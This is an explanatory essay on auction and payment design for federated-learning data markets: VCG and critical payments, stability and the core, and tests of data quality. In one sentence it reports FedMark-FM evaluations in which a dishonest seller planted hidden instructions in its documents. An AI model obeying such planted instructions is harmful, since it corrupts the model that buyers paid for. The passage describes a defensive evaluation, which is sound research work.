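Applying VCG to each seller instead of each pair fixes this. Without the cheaper owner, the best pair would be the owner at 9 and the drone at 4, and the surplus would fall from 10 to 7. The cheaper owner therefore receives 6 + (10 − 7) = 9. Without the cheaper drone, the surplus would be 9, so its operator receives 4 + (10 − 9) = 5. Neither payment depends on the seller's own bid, so neither seller can gain by lying. The buyer still pays 14 in total.

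This is a small case of the hiring-a-team problem, in which a buyer needs several sellers to complete one job. *Frugal Mechanism Design via Spectral Techniques* (Chen, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) describes VCG for this problem as paying each team member its critical payment.

Separate payments can cost the buyer more when sellers can't change partners. Suppose the drone offered at 4 can reach only the first district and the drone offered at 5 only the second. If either member of the cheaper pair dropped out, the buyer would have to use the other pair, which costs 14. The owner could have bid up to 10, or the drone operator up to 8, and still won, so the buyer pays 18 in total instead of 14.

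The excess can grow with the size of the team. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a team of $n$ sellers with no costs competes with one seller whose cost is 1, and VCG pays each member of the team 1, for a total of $n$.

The first payment rule avoids these high totals but does not ensure honest bidding. Separate payments also give partners more to gain from colluding, a known weakness of VCG that *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* (2017) illustrates with power suppliers.

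### When the next pair includes the winner

Another problem with the greedy assignment's payment rule is that the next pair in the buyer's list often includes one of the winners. Suppose both drones cost 4. The cheaper owner can work with either drone, so the best two pairs both have a surplus of 10. The winners together receive 20 − 10 = 10, which only covers their costs, so the owner makes no profit.

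If the owner bids 8, both of its pairs have a surplus of 8 and still rank above the other owner's pairs, which have a surplus of 7. The winning pair now receives 20 − 8 = 12, of which the owner gets 8 and makes a profit of 2. The owner is in effect setting its own pay, and it can bid up to 9 before the other owner replaces it.

Cheng and colleagues overlook this because their proof assumes that the next pair's surplus doesn't depend on the winners' bids. That is true only if the next pair includes neither winner. When a drone costs the same wherever it flies and the value depends only on the district, the next pair always shares a seller with the winning pair, since replacing one member costs no more than replacing both. Differences in flying costs can change the ranking, but two similar drones near the same district will often produce pairs that rank next to each other.

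This may explain why honest sellers earned so little in the simulated auction. The eight winning pairs made about 0.45 in total on joint bids of about 35.6, a margin of just over 1%. A seller who earns almost nothing from an honest bid risks little by bidding higher.

The proof also wrongly assumes that a pair always loses if it drops in the buyer's list. The pair that moves ahead of it may already be working for another buyer. Leaving the drones aside, suppose a buyer's list contains owner A with a surplus of 10, owner B with 9 and owner C with 4, and another buyer has already taken B in a more valuable trade. If A bids honestly, its payment depends on B's surplus, and A earns 10 − 9 = 1. If A raises its bid by 5, its surplus falls to 5 and it drops below B, but it still wins because B isn't available. Its payment now depends on C's surplus, and it earns 10 − 4 = 6.

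The auctioneer could fix both errors by rerunning the greedy assignment without each winning seller to find that seller's critical payment. This would make the auction truthful if every seller had only one price for one job.

### Sellers with several prices

In Cheng and colleagues' market, each owner submits a price for every buyer, which causes problems even when owners don't need drones. In the running example, buyer X's trade with owner A has a surplus of 10 and its trade with B has a surplus of 8. Buyer Y can use only A, for a surplus of 9. If A bids honestly, the greedy rule assigns it to X. B is A's only competitor for that job, so the critical payment gives A a profit of 10 − 8 = 2.

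Suppose A raises its price for X by 3, so that this trade appears to be worth only 7. The greedy rule now assigns A to Y, where A has no competition and earns 9. The lie also improves the assignment here, since X can still hire B and the total rises to 17. But A raises its price only for its own profit, and in other markets the same strategy can lower welfare.

A different payment rule can't solve this. *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions* proves that no payments can make a greedy auction truthful when a bidder wants either of two packages, and the same reasoning applies here. A's payment for a job can't depend on A's own prices, or A would quote whichever prices earned it the most. So when everyone else's bids are fixed, A must be offered one fixed payment for working for X and another for working for Y.

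Suppose X and Y both value A's work at 20. If A's surplus with Y is below 8, the greedy rule gives A the job with X when A's price for it is below 12, and gives B that job when A's price is above 12. In the second case, A works for Y. For honesty to be best on both sides of this threshold, an owner whose cost for X is exactly 12 must be indifferent between the two jobs:

- If A's cost for Y is 19, it loses 7 less by choosing X, so the payment for Y must be 7 higher than the payment for X.
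- If A's cost for Y is 13, the payment for Y must be only 1 higher.

The two payments can't satisfy both conditions. The greedy rule chooses between A and B for X without counting A's surplus with Y, but A takes that surplus into account.

Asking each owner for a single cost per record wouldn't be enough either. Suppose X wants 2,000 records from A and values them at 12, while Y wants 5,000 and values them at 15. B again offers X a surplus of 8. If A's cost is 2.1 per thousand records, A offers X a surplus of 7.8, so B works for X and A works for Y. If A's cost is 1.9, A offers X a surplus of 8.2 and works for X instead. For A to report 2.1 honestly, Y must pay at least 6.3 more than X, because the extra 3,000 records cost A that much. But for A to report 1.9 honestly, Y must pay at most 5.7 more.

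VCG doesn't have this problem when it uses the best assignment, which sends A to Y and B to X for a total of 17. Without A the total would be 8, so A earns 17 − 8 = 9 by bidding honestly, as much as it earned by lying under the greedy rule. Without B the total would be 10, so B earns 7.

*Truthful Mechanisms via Greedy Iterative Packing* (2009) notes that VCG payments may not be truthful when the assignment is approximate. With the greedy assignment in the running example, the VCG formula would give A a profit of 10 − 8 = 2 for honest bids and 9 for the lie, the same as critical payments would. To use VCG with an exact assignment in Cheng and colleagues' market with 14 buyers, the auctioneer would have to solve the assignment problem at most 29 times, once with all sellers and once with each winning seller left out.

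Other auctions avoid the problem by restricting the bids. Jiao and colleagues allow each owner only one package of channels and have only one buyer. Liu and colleagues, in their auctions for buyers with budgets, note that an owner might misreport its cost to get a different buyer and higher pay. They give each owner a single cost for all buyers and pay winners their critical payments. A single cost is reasonable if the buyers want similar models trained on the same data, but less so if one job uses photos that someone has to label and another uses temperature readings that a sensor records automatically.

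*Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions* suggests that greedy auctions may work fairly well when bidders know little about each other. If a bidder used a separate agent for each of its bids, and each agent considered only its own bid, they would all bid honestly. Owner A can gain from its lie only by guessing that Y has no alternative. An owner who guesses wrong could end up with a worse job or none, but in a market that runs every day, owners could learn which buyers have few options.

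### Why buyers might lie

The payments also depend on what the buyers report. Cheng and colleagues note that other papers often overlook buyers' honesty, and argue that buyers have nothing to gain by lying. Their argument covers only the minimum data size each buyer requests. A buyer who asks for too little may get too small a dataset, and one who asks for too much may have to pay more. But the auctioneer also needs the buyers' valuations, which buyers can lie about.

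Under either of Cheng and colleagues' rules, a buyer can pay less by understating how much it values a dataset. Suppose it values one district's 8,000 records at 28.3 and another's 5,000 records at 24.0, and two pairs with no seller in common offer these datasets for 5 and 4 respectively. The surpluses are 23.3 and 20, so the first pair wins and receives 28.3 − 20 = 8.3. If the buyer claims that the larger dataset is worth only 26, the first pair still wins but receives 6. If only one pair is suitable, an honest buyer pays its full value and gains nothing, so it has even more reason to understate that value.

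When several buyers do this, the auction can choose a worse assignment. In the running example with VCG payments, A and B earn 16 of the total surplus of 17, X gets 1, and Y gets nothing. X could raise its surplus to 7.9 by understating the value of B's data by 6.9, because the best assignment would still appear to be worth 10.1, slightly more than the 10 from matching X with A. Y could raise its surplus to 6.9 by understating the value of A's data by the same amount. But if both do it, the best assignment appears to be worth only 1.1 + 2.1 = 3.2, so the auctioneer matches X with A and leaves Y unmatched, and welfare falls from 17 to 10.

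### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Better payment rules can't remove this conflict entirely. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, consider one buyer and one seller who may trade a single item. Each knows only their own value or cost and the range that the other's could come from. If these ranges overlap and every amount within them is possible, no trading rule can have all four of these properties:

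- The trade takes place exactly when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost.
- Both sides do best by reporting honestly, at least on average and when the other side is honest.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside the trade has to subsidise it.

Suppose a buyer's value for a hospital's training work and the hospital's cost are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If they trade whenever the value is higher, a buyer with a value of 0.6 trades 60% of the time. This buyer could pretend to have a value of 0.59. It would then trade 59% of the time on the terms meant for a buyer at 0.59, and gain 0.01 more from each trade than that buyer does. To keep the buyer at 0.6 honest, the rule must therefore let it earn at least 0.59 × 0.01 more than the buyer at 0.59. Adding up these steps from 0 shows that a buyer with value $v$ must earn at least

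$$\int_0^v t\,dt = \frac{v^2}{2},$$

which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same reasoning, the hospital must earn at least 1/6 on average. Together they need 1/3, but the trades produce an average surplus of only 1/6. Someone else would have to provide the missing 1/6.

Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades have to fail. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the best rule in this example allows a trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4. The value exceeds the cost in 50% of cases, but by at least 1/4 in only 28%. The lost trades are the least valuable ones, so the rule still achieves 84% of the possible surplus. Other distributions of values and costs can be worse, but Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best rule always achieves at least half of the possible expected surplus, which is the highest possible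 guarantee.

The theorem doesn't apply if everyone knows that the buyer's value is higher than the seller's cost. This is true of any single buyer and seller in Cheng and colleagues' simulations. Using their ranges for data, flying and transmission, the seller's cost is at most about 16, while the buyer's value is at least about 19. Both would therefore always accept a fixed price of 17, and neither would have a reason to lie. But a fixed price wouldn't determine which buyer should get which district, and real buyers may not know beforehand that a model is worth its cost.

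A fixed price also works when the ranges overlap, if the goal is only to make every trade that both sides accept at that price. But *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* (Segal-Halevi and Hassidim, 2017) shows that the problem returns when a buyer and seller could trade several kinds of goods. With three kinds, such as photos, temperature readings and motion records, no truthful rule can guarantee more than a third of the best possible surplus at the given prices.

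In larger markets, the auctioneer can get both sides to bid honestly by giving up one trade. *Efficient Two-Sided Markets with Limited Information* (2020) describes economist R. Preston McAfee's double auction for identical items, which keeps all but the least valuable trade. Suppose three buyers value a standard training job at 20, 16 and 12, and three data owners can do it at costs of 4, 6 and 9. The auctioneer cancels the trade between the buyer at 12 and the owner at 9 and uses their bids as prices. The other two buyers pay 12 each, and the other two owners receive 9 each. None of these four can change their own price, and the auctioneer needs no subsidy because it has 6 left over. Cancelling the trade reduces welfare from 29 to 26.

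Cheng and colleagues considered McAfee's auction but found it hard to use in their market, where districts offer several types of data and buyers also need drones. McAfee's auction would suit a market where many buyers want the same kind of training and don't mind which owners provide it.

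## Is the resulting assignment stable?

After an auction, a buyer and a seller may notice that they would both do better by ignoring the result and trading with each other. If this happens often, the assignment breaks down, however carefully the auctioneer calculated it. Cheng and colleagues therefore include a theorem that their greedy auction is stable, meaning, by their definition, that no buyer or seller has an incentive to deviate from the result.

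Their proof covers one party at a time. A winning seller never makes a loss and, they write, "cannot refuse to deliver services". A buyer who quits gets no model and gains nothing. A buyer who would prefer a different trade can't have it, because the auctioneer's ranking decides who trades, and they say this ranking maximises total surplus.

The point about sellers is circular, because any assignment is stable if the rules forbid sellers to leave. The point about the ranking is wrong, since the greedy rule can miss the best assignment. The proof also omits the case where two parties leave together.

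### A better deal outside the auction

In the running example, the greedy rule gives A to X. A earns 2 and X keeps 8, while Y and B get nothing.

Y and A could share a surplus of 9 instead. If Y offers A a profit of 5, A gains 3 and Y gains 4. X loses A but can hire B, and X still keeps 8 if B works at cost. The switch adds 7 to the total surplus and need not hurt anyone.

A contract could prevent this. Y can offer A a profit of at most 9, which is 7 more than A earns from X, so a penalty above 7 would keep A with X. But it would also keep the total surplus at 10, when 17 is possible.

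The greedy assignment would be stable if buyers and sellers had to split every surplus in the same fixed proportions. With an equal split, A would earn 5 from X and only 4.5 from Y, so A would stay with X. The greedy rule skips a trade only when one of its members is already in a trade with at least as much surplus, so that member wouldn't want to move. This argument fails once Y can offer A more than the fixed share, as it can in any market where the parties negotiate prices.

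### The core

Economists use a stricter test, called the core. An outcome is in the core if no group of buyers and sellers could break away, trade among themselves and all do better. A group that could do so is a blocking group. In symbols, if $u_i$ is the profit of participant $i$ and $w(S)$ is the highest total surplus that a group $S$ can create alone, the profits must add up to the surplus of the whole market, and every group must satisfy

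$$\sum_{i \in S} u_i \ge w(S).$$

When each buyer and each seller makes at most one trade, we can test stability by checking only individuals and buyer-seller pairs. A larger group can create surplus only through such pairs, so if no individual or pair can gain by leaving, no larger group can either.

No payments could put the greedy assignment in the core. A would have to earn at least 9 not to leave with Y, and X would have to keep at least 8 not to leave with B, but the trade between X and A produces only 10 of the 17 needed. The same is true of any suboptimal assignment, so in every simulated auction where Cheng and colleagues' greedy rule missed the optimum, some buyer, district and drone could have gained by leaving together, whatever the payments.

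### Two-sided markets

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proved in 1972 that a market in which each buyer and seller makes at most one trade always has a nonempty core, as Núñez and Rafels recount in *A Survey on Assignment Markets*. Shapley and Shubik also proved that every outcome in the core uses an assignment with the highest possible welfare.

The proof compares the smallest total profit that would leave no pair wanting to break away with the surplus of the best assignment. In the example, X and B need at least 8 between them, and Y and A need at least 9, so the total profit must be at least 17, which is also the surplus of the best assignment. Linear programming theory shows that this smallest total always equals the best surplus when the auctioneer can also accept fractions of trades. With only two sides, allowing fractions never increases the surplus, so the best assignment always produces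 just enough to leave no pair wanting to break away.

The best assignment in the example matches X with B and Y with A. Call A's profit $a$ and B's profit $b$. X then keeps $8 - b$ and Y keeps $9 - a$. X and A could create 10 together, so they must already have at least that much:

$$(8 - b) + a \ge 10, \quad\text{or}\quad a \ge b + 2.$$

As long as nobody makes a loss, any profits that satisfy this condition are in the core. The table gives three of them.

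| Outcome in the core | A | B | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the buyers | 2 | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| Midpoint | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Best for the sellers | 9 | 7 | 1 | 0 |

The VCG profits in the last row meet the condition exactly, since 9 = 7 + 2. A seller's VCG profit is the amount it adds to the market's total surplus, and Núñez and Rafels report that this is also the most it can earn in the core. In a two-sided market, all sellers can earn their maximum at once, even though they compete. VCG with the best assignment is therefore both stable and truthful for the sellers.

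It also gives the buyers the worst outcome in the core. The midpoint, which Núñez and Rafels trace to a 1980 proposal for a fairer division, would be better for the buyers. But a seller's pay would then depend partly on its own bid, which would give sellers a reason to lie.

### Adding drones

A three-sided market may have an empty core. Atay and Núñez (2019), in *A note on the relationship between the core and stable sets*, credit this finding to Kaneko and Wooders (1982). The smallest example has two buyers, two districts and two drones. With only one buyer, the core is not empty, because that buyer could keep the whole surplus of the best trade and no group could offer it more.

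The earlier example of fractional trades shows that the core can be empty. Only one of its three trades, each worth 10, can take place: buyer 1 with district C and drone F, buyer 1 with district D and drone E, or buyer 2 with district C and drone E. If the first takes place, buyer 1 and district C can't both earn more than 5. If buyer 1 earns 5 or less, district D and drone E, who have no work, can offer it more. If district C earns 5 or less, buyer 2 and drone E can do the same. Whichever trade replaces the first is open to the same kind of offer. For no group to gain by leaving, the total profit would have to be 15, which the three half-trades would produce, but a whole trade yields only 10.

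For markets of this size, Lucas found an exact test in 1995. Let $a_{ijk}$ be the surplus of buyer $i$ with district $j$ and drone $k$, and number the parties so that the best assignment consists of the trades worth $a_{111}$ and $a_{222}$. The core exists exactly when

$$a_{111} + 2a_{222} \ge a_{122} + a_{212} + a_{221} \quad\text{and}\quad 2a_{111} + a_{222} \ge a_{112} + a_{121} + a_{211}.$$

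The three trades on the right of the first inequality include each member of the first trade once and each member of the second trade twice, so their members' profits add up to the left side. That total must be large enough to keep all three groups from leaving. The second inequality works the same way. Atay and Núñez give an example in which the core is empty even though all eight possible trades are worthwhile, with surpluses from 1 to 5. The best assignment has trades worth 3 and 4, so the left side is 3 + 8 = 11, while the right side is 14.

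Some three-sided markets always have a core. Núñez and Rafels describe one, due to Stuart, with suppliers, firms and buyers, where the surplus of a trade is the sum of two amounts, one that depends on the supplier and the firm and one that depends on the firm and the buyer. Cheng and colleagues' market would have this form if flying were free, with the buyer of the model in the firm's place. The same condition would also make the best assignment easy to find.

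With flying costs, their simulated market still passes Lucas's test when there are two parties on each side, because every trade is worthwhile and each part of a trade's surplus depends on only two of its three parties. The left side of each inequality then exceeds the right by half the sum of the margins by which the best assignment beats the other three ways of making two trades. This argument doesn't extend to larger markets, and Cheng and colleagues don't report whether any of theirs had an empty core.

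Even when a three-sided market has a nonempty core, the VCG outcome can lie outside it. In an example from Núñez and Rafels, the best assignment has trades worth 3 and 2. One party adds 3 to the total surplus, so its VCG profit would be 3, but it can earn at most 2 in any core outcome.

### Sellers who need each other

VCG payments can also fall outside the core when there is just one buyer. In the earlier example of partners who can't switch, the owner has a cost of 6 and the drone operator has a cost of 4. VCG pays them a total of 18, although a competing pair could do the job at a cost of 14. The buyer and the losing pair could agree on a price of 16 instead, which would save the buyer 2 and give the pair a profit of 2.

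Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, consider this kind of problem a main reason why VCG is rare in practice. In the ordinary auctions they write about, the problem is low revenue. In one example, two companies would each pay $2 billion for one radio licence, and a third would pay $2 billion for a pair. The first two win and pay nothing. In a reverse auction, the buyer would instead pay too much. They prove that whenever the VCG outcome is outside the core, the party running the auction does worse than in every core outcome.

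Collusion and false names make matters worse. *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* has an example where an operator needs 800 megawatts. Two suppliers offer half each, for $100 and $400, and a third offers the whole amount for $600. VCG pays the first two $200 and $500, a total of $700, which is more than the third supplier asked. If the first two both bid zero, each receives $600. A single supplier with a cost of, say, $900 could enter as two suppliers, bid zero under both names, and receive $1,200 for a job that should have gone to the third supplier. Someone who owns many phones could try this in a federated learning market by registering them as separate data owners.

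Ausubel and Milgrom show that these problems disappear if bidders treat the items as substitutes. For a buyer of data, this means that a price rise by one owner never makes the buyer drop another. Interchangeable datasets satisfy this condition, but diminishing returns alone aren't enough. Suppose the three owners of patient records from earlier, who hold records 1 to 4, 5 to 8 and 2 to 6, each have a cost of 5, and each different record is worth 2 to the buyer. The buyer does best by choosing the first two owners, for a surplus of 16 − 10 = 6. Without either of them, it does best by choosing the third owner alone, for a surplus of 5, so VCG pays the first two 6 each. The buyer keeps 16 − 12 = 4, but it and the third owner could share 5 by dealing with each other instead.

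The first two owners aren't substitutes here, because if either asked for 7, the buyer would drop both and hire the third. Diminishing returns keep the total payment of 12 below the data's value of 16, but not low enough to stop the buyer from leaving.

### Core-selecting payments

A core-selecting auction keeps the best assignment but chooses payments that, based on the submitted bids, leave no blocking group. Paying every winner its own bid would satisfy this rule, but sellers would then inflate their bids. Designers therefore usually choose the core payments that are best for the sellers and, if several qualify, the ones closest to the VCG payments.

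Payments to the owner and drone operator above can total at most 14, the price of the competing pair. VCG would give each a profit of 4, but the closest profits within this limit are 2 each, so the owner receives 8 and the drone operator 6.

The auction is no longer truthful. If the owner bids 7 instead of 6, the two bids add up to 11, which leaves 3 to share. The owner receives 7 + 1.5 = 8.5 and gains 0.5 by lying. With a bid just under 10, it could get almost 10, its VCG payment. The most a seller can gain by lying is always its VCG payment minus its core payment, which is 2 for each seller here and 4 in total. If the auctioneer paid each seller its bid, the total possible gain would be 8. But if both sellers raise their bids at once, they can lose the auction. If the owner bids 9 and the drone operator bids 6, they lose to the pair at 14, and welfare falls from 10 to 6.

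In return, core-selecting payments give the buyer some protection against manipulation. *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* proves that under these payments, a group of sellers who would lose with honest bids can't profit by changing their bids together. A seller who uses several names can't earn more than its honest VCG profit. No payment rule can protect the buyer if all the sellers raise their bids together.

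Cheng and colleagues' VCG payment to the pair is also 14 in this example, and their split of 8.40 to 5.60 is in the core only if the partners can't switch. The buyer keeps 6 and the owner earns 2.40, a total of 8.40, but with the other drone, which costs 5, they could create 20 − 6 − 5 = 9. Paying each seller separately by VCG would avoid this.

Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm (2025), in *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions*, explain that if the VCG outcome is outside the core and the auctioneer knows nothing about the bidders beforehand, no truthful auction can select from the core. Their new result is that prior knowledge can remove this conflict. If the auctioneer knows that the owner's cost is at most 8, it can compare the market with one where the owner's cost is 8, instead of one without the owner, which lowers the payment. In the example, the owner would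 then receive 6 + (10 − 8) = 8. If the drone operator's cost is at most 6, the same calculation gives it 6. The total of 14 is in the core, and neither payment depends on the seller's own bid. However, an auctioneer who guessed these limits too low could drive away sellers with higher costs.

Governments in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and several other countries have used core-selecting auctions to sell radio spectrum. Researchers still disagree about how well these auctions work once bidders respond strategically. Prasad and colleagues cite one analysis in which the resulting prices can be further from the true core than VCG prices, and another that finds the opposite. Both kinds of result come from auctions with fewer than ten items and fewer than ten bidders, so they are weak evidence about a market with dozens of districts and drones.

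## How can a buyer tell whether the data is as good as claimed?

A payment rule can remove the reason to lie about costs, but sellers also describe their data, and the auctions of Jiao and colleagues and of Zeng and colleagues accept these descriptions without checking them. In the scoring auction described earlier, three sellers compete for two places, and the weakest has a score of 3. The seller whose qualities earn 8 points can ask for almost 5 and still win. If it claims qualities worth 12 points, it can ask for almost 9. The buyer can blacklist this seller only after noticing the lie, and in federated learning the buyer never sees the data.

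### Paying for information instead of samples

The problem is easier to analyse when the buyer does receive the data. Hu, Wainwright and Bates (2026), in *Buying Data of Unknown Quality*, study a buyer who wants to estimate a single number, such as the average blood pressure in a town. Sellers differ in their cost per sample, $c$, and in the variance of their samples, $V$, which measures how widely individual readings scatter. A clinic's readings might have a lower variance than those from cheap home devices. If the buyer purchases $n$ samples at a price of $p$ each, its loss is

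$$\beta\,\frac{V}{n} + p\,n,$$

where $V/n$ is the expected squared error of the estimate and $\beta$ is the amount the buyer would pay to avoid one unit of error.

Suppose first that the buyer knows every seller's variance. Each seller bids a price per sample, and its score is $s = pV$, the price of one unit of information. The lowest score wins. If $s_{(2)}$ is the runner-up's score, the winner receives $s_{(2)}/V$ per sample, and the buyer takes the number of samples that minimises its loss at that price:

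$$n = V\sqrt{\frac{\beta}{s_{(2)}}}.$$

This is a second-price auction for information, so each seller's best bid is an honest price. Suppose $\beta$ is 80,000. Seller 1 has a cost of 2 and a variance of 3, for a score of 6. Seller 2 has a cost of 4 and a variance of 2, for a score of 8. Seller 1 wins, although its data is worse, and sells 300 samples at 2.67 each. It receives 800, spends 600 and earns 200. The buyer's total loss is 1,600, made up of 800 for the error and 800 for the data. A buyer who also knew seller 1's cost could have reduced the loss to 1,386, so the sellers' private knowledge of their costs adds about 15%.

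Now suppose that only the sellers know their variances, and seller 1 claims 2 instead of 3. The total payment, $\sqrt{\beta s_{(2)}}$, stays at 800 because it doesn't depend on the winner's claim, but the buyer now asks for only 200 samples. Seller 1 spends 400 and makes a profit of 400, twice as much as before. The estimate has an error of 3/200, which raises the buyer's loss to 2,000.

Such lies can also change the winner. If seller 1's cost were 3, its honest score would be 9 and seller 2 would win. By claiming a variance of 2, seller 1 gets a score of 6, wins, and earns 200. The buyer's loss rises from about 1,700 to 2,000.

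### A lenient test

Hu and colleagues add a test after delivery. The buyer estimates the variance from the samples and, if the estimate is higher than the seller claimed, cancels the contract and pays nothing. The seller then loses the money it spent on the samples. If the buyer could measure the variance exactly, sellers would do best by reporting both their cost and their variance honestly.

A real estimate from a few hundred samples is too high about half the time, even when the seller is honest. Seller 1 needs at least a 75% chance of passing to cover its costs, since it spends 600 to receive 800. It would therefore do better to stay out of the auction than to face a strict test honestly. Hu and colleagues instead compare the claim with a lower confidence bound, which is the estimate minus a safety margin:

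$$S^2 - z\sqrt{\frac{\hat\mu_4 - S^4}{n}}$$

Here $S^2$ is the variance of the delivered samples, $\hat\mu_4$ is the average fourth power of their distances from the mean, and $z$ sets the margin. At $z = 1.645$, an honest seller fails about 5% of the time when the sample is large. The table gives seller 1's expected profit for different claims, assuming normally distributed readings and rounded to the nearest 5.

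| Claimed variance | Samples sold | No test | Strict test | Lenient test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 200 | 400 | −400 | −385 |
| 2.8 | 280 | 240 | −375 | 120 |
| 3.0 (true) | 300 | 200 | −180 | 175 |
| 3.2 | 320 | 160 | 10 | 160 |
| 3.4 | 340 | 120 | 85 | 120 |

Without a test, a seller earns the most by exaggerating the quality of its data as much as possible. The strict test stops exaggeration but gives the seller an incentive to considerably understate the quality. Under the lenient test, the seller's most profitable claim is close to the truth.

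Hu and colleagues prove a general version of this. Each seller can make a nearly honest report, stating a variance slightly higher than the true one and adding a small mark-up to its price to cover the remaining risk of failing the buyer's test. Whatever the other sellers report, no other report does much better, and the seller doesn't lose money on average. Both adjustments shrink as the buyer buys more data. With a well-behaved test, buying a hundred times as many samples reduces the bound on the adjustments by a factor of about seven.

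The proof assumes that costs and variances lie within known limits and that the seller's own are not at the upper end. It also assumes that the buyer values accuracy enough to buy many samples, and that the test's estimate approaches the true quality as the sample grows. The theorem measures the gain from lying relative to the size of the deal, so the gain in money may not be small in a large purchase.

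A buyer who runs the test alone could also get the data free by falsely declaring that an honest seller had failed, because in the main analysis the buyer keeps the data when the test fails.

Hu and colleagues tested the auction on a more realistic task using CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with labels from many people. The buyer wants to know how often an image classifier agrees with a human. Sellers supply human labels, and the quality of a seller's data is the number of independent labels per photograph. A seller can overstate this number by reusing labels or hiring people who copy each other. The simulation has ten sellers, each with 2 to 10 independent labels per photograph. Hu and colleagues calculated which quality claim would be most profitable for one seller, assuming that it reports its cost honestly and that the others are honest about everything.

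Without a test, this seller did best by exaggerating as much as possible. Under a strict test, its best claim was far fewer labels than it had, while under a lenient one it was only slightly fewer. As the buyer put more weight on accuracy, the best claim moved towards the truth under both tests and got there faster under the lenient one. The experiment used labels from a statistical model fitted to the real ones and involved no actual sellers, so it supports the calculation of incentives but not predictions of how people would behave.

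### When the buyer receives only model updates

In federated learning, the buyer can still delay payment and cancel it if a test fails, but the rest of the design is harder to apply.

A buyer of blood-pressure readings can count them, but a buyer of federated training never receives the records. A data owner who promises to train on 300 records can therefore train on 100 and save two thirds of the computation. Overstating the number also gives the owner more influence on the model, because the usual averaging rule weights each update by the reported number of examples. In the earlier case of three devices with 100, 300 and 600 examples, the smallest device has 10% of the influence. If it reports 1,000 examples, its share rises to 53%.

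The test also needs many observations. Three hundred readings give 300 observations, but an owner sends only one update per round, so the buyer has ten observations after ten rounds. These are related, and each depends on the current model as well as the owner's data. The class-mix estimates in *Whispers of Data* might serve as a test, but they were close mainly for common classes, and Hu and colleagues require an estimate that converges on the true quality.

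The test also assumes that the seller sends genuine samples. A seller who sent the same blood-pressure reading 200 times would pass easily, because the variance would be zero. Model updates are no harder to fake, since an owner can return a slightly altered copy of the model it received.

Finally, Hu and colleagues' auction buys from only one seller, because the cheapest source of information about a single number is always the best. A federated buyer usually hires several owners, and the value of each owner's data depends on what the others hold. Hu and colleagues leave that case to future work. They suggest that sellers who can't express their quality as a number could submit a small pilot dataset for the buyer to compare later with the full delivery. This check wouldn't work for a hospital that can't release its records, because the buyer would never receive the full dataset.

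Ayyoubzadeh, Shahnazari and colleagues (2025), in *Designing DSIC Mechanisms for Data Sharing*, avoid quality claims by having the buyer score the data before the auction. Each seller's rank depends on

$$\frac{\text{bid}}{q \times \hat\phi},$$

where $q$ is an audited score between 0 and 1 for properties such as cleanliness and novelty, and $\hat\phi$ estimates how much the data would improve the model. The auctioneer accepts sellers in this order while their bids fit the budget, and pays critical payments. An auditor would have to read the data to score it, which suits a publisher selling text better than a phone owner in a federation. The payments can also exceed the budget, despite a claim to the contrary. With a budget of 12 and equally good sellers bidding 2, 3, 4 and 9, the first three win, and their critical payments are 5, 6 and 7, which add up to 18.

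### Measuring contribution after training

A buyer who can't check the data can try to measure how much it improved the model. One way is to train the model without one owner's data and see how much accuracy falls. This fails when datasets overlap. Suppose a hospital has a valuable dataset and another seller has a copy. Removing either one leaves accuracy unchanged, so both appear worthless.

Suppose one seller copies another's data, and the data is worth 12 to the buyer. The Shapley value, which divides the total by each seller's average contribution, would give each of them 6. But the copier could then register under three names and collect 9 of the 12. To prevent this, *FedMark-FM* groups near-identical contributions and pays less for them. It estimates Shapley values from a sample of groups of sellers and pays for the lower end of the range in which the true value probably lies. If two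 sellers both have an estimated contribution of 10, but the margin of error is 1 for one and 6 for the other, it pays them for 9 and 4.

Unlike the lenient test, this one puts the burden of uncertainty on the seller. It discourages sellers from submitting data whose effect is hard to measure, which may include the rare data that a buyer most needs. Sellers lose less when the estimates are more precise. The method in *FedMark-FM* produced ranges 0.014 wide on average, compared with 0.33 for a simpler method. In tests where a dishonest seller planted hidden instructions in its documents, the model was 7.5 to 8.1 percentage points more accurate with this method than when sellers were paid by volume, by the loss from removing each seller, or by an ordinary Shapley estimate. These tests don't show how well the method would work for the repeated averaging of a small model.

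If the final payment depends on measured contribution, an honest owner also bears the risk of a bad measurement and has to raise its bid to cover that risk. The buyer can instead use the measurements the next time it hires.

### Ranking sellers by reputation

Zhang, Wu and Pan (2021) propose a design called RRAFL in *Incentive Mechanism for Horizontal Federated Learning Based on Reputation and Reverse Auction*. Tu and colleagues explain that it uses reputation as an indirect measure of data quality and ranks candidates by $b_i/r_i$, the bid per unit of reputation, as Liu and colleagues do in their auctions for several buyers. An owner who bids 6 with a reputation of 0.9 (a ratio of 6.7) ranks ahead of one who bids 5 with a reputation of 0.5 (a ratio of 10). According to Tang and colleagues, RRAFL bases reputation on past contributions to the trained model. The buyer therefore doesn't need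 to know the overall mix of the data, as it would with a distance measure like the one Jiao and colleagues use.

In such a ranking, a good reputation is worth money. If the first owner left out asks for 10 times its reputation score, an owner with a reputation of 0.9 can ask for up to 9 and still win, while an owner with a reputation of 0.6 can ask for only 6. Suppose the owner with the 0.9 reputation gains 2 by training on too little data, and its reputation falls by a third, to 0.6. At the same cutoff, it can ask for 3 less in the next auction, which is more than it gained. This threat deters the owner of a phone that sells training every night, but has little effect on a hospital that expects to sell once.

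Yang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning Incentive Mechanism under Buyers' Auction Market*, give an explicit rule for updating reputations. After task $\tau$, the buyer calculates each owner's contribution $\zeta_i$ and combines it with the old reputation:

$$\varepsilon_i^{(\tau)} = w_1\,\varepsilon_i^{(\tau-1)} + w_2\,\zeta_i^{(\tau)}$$

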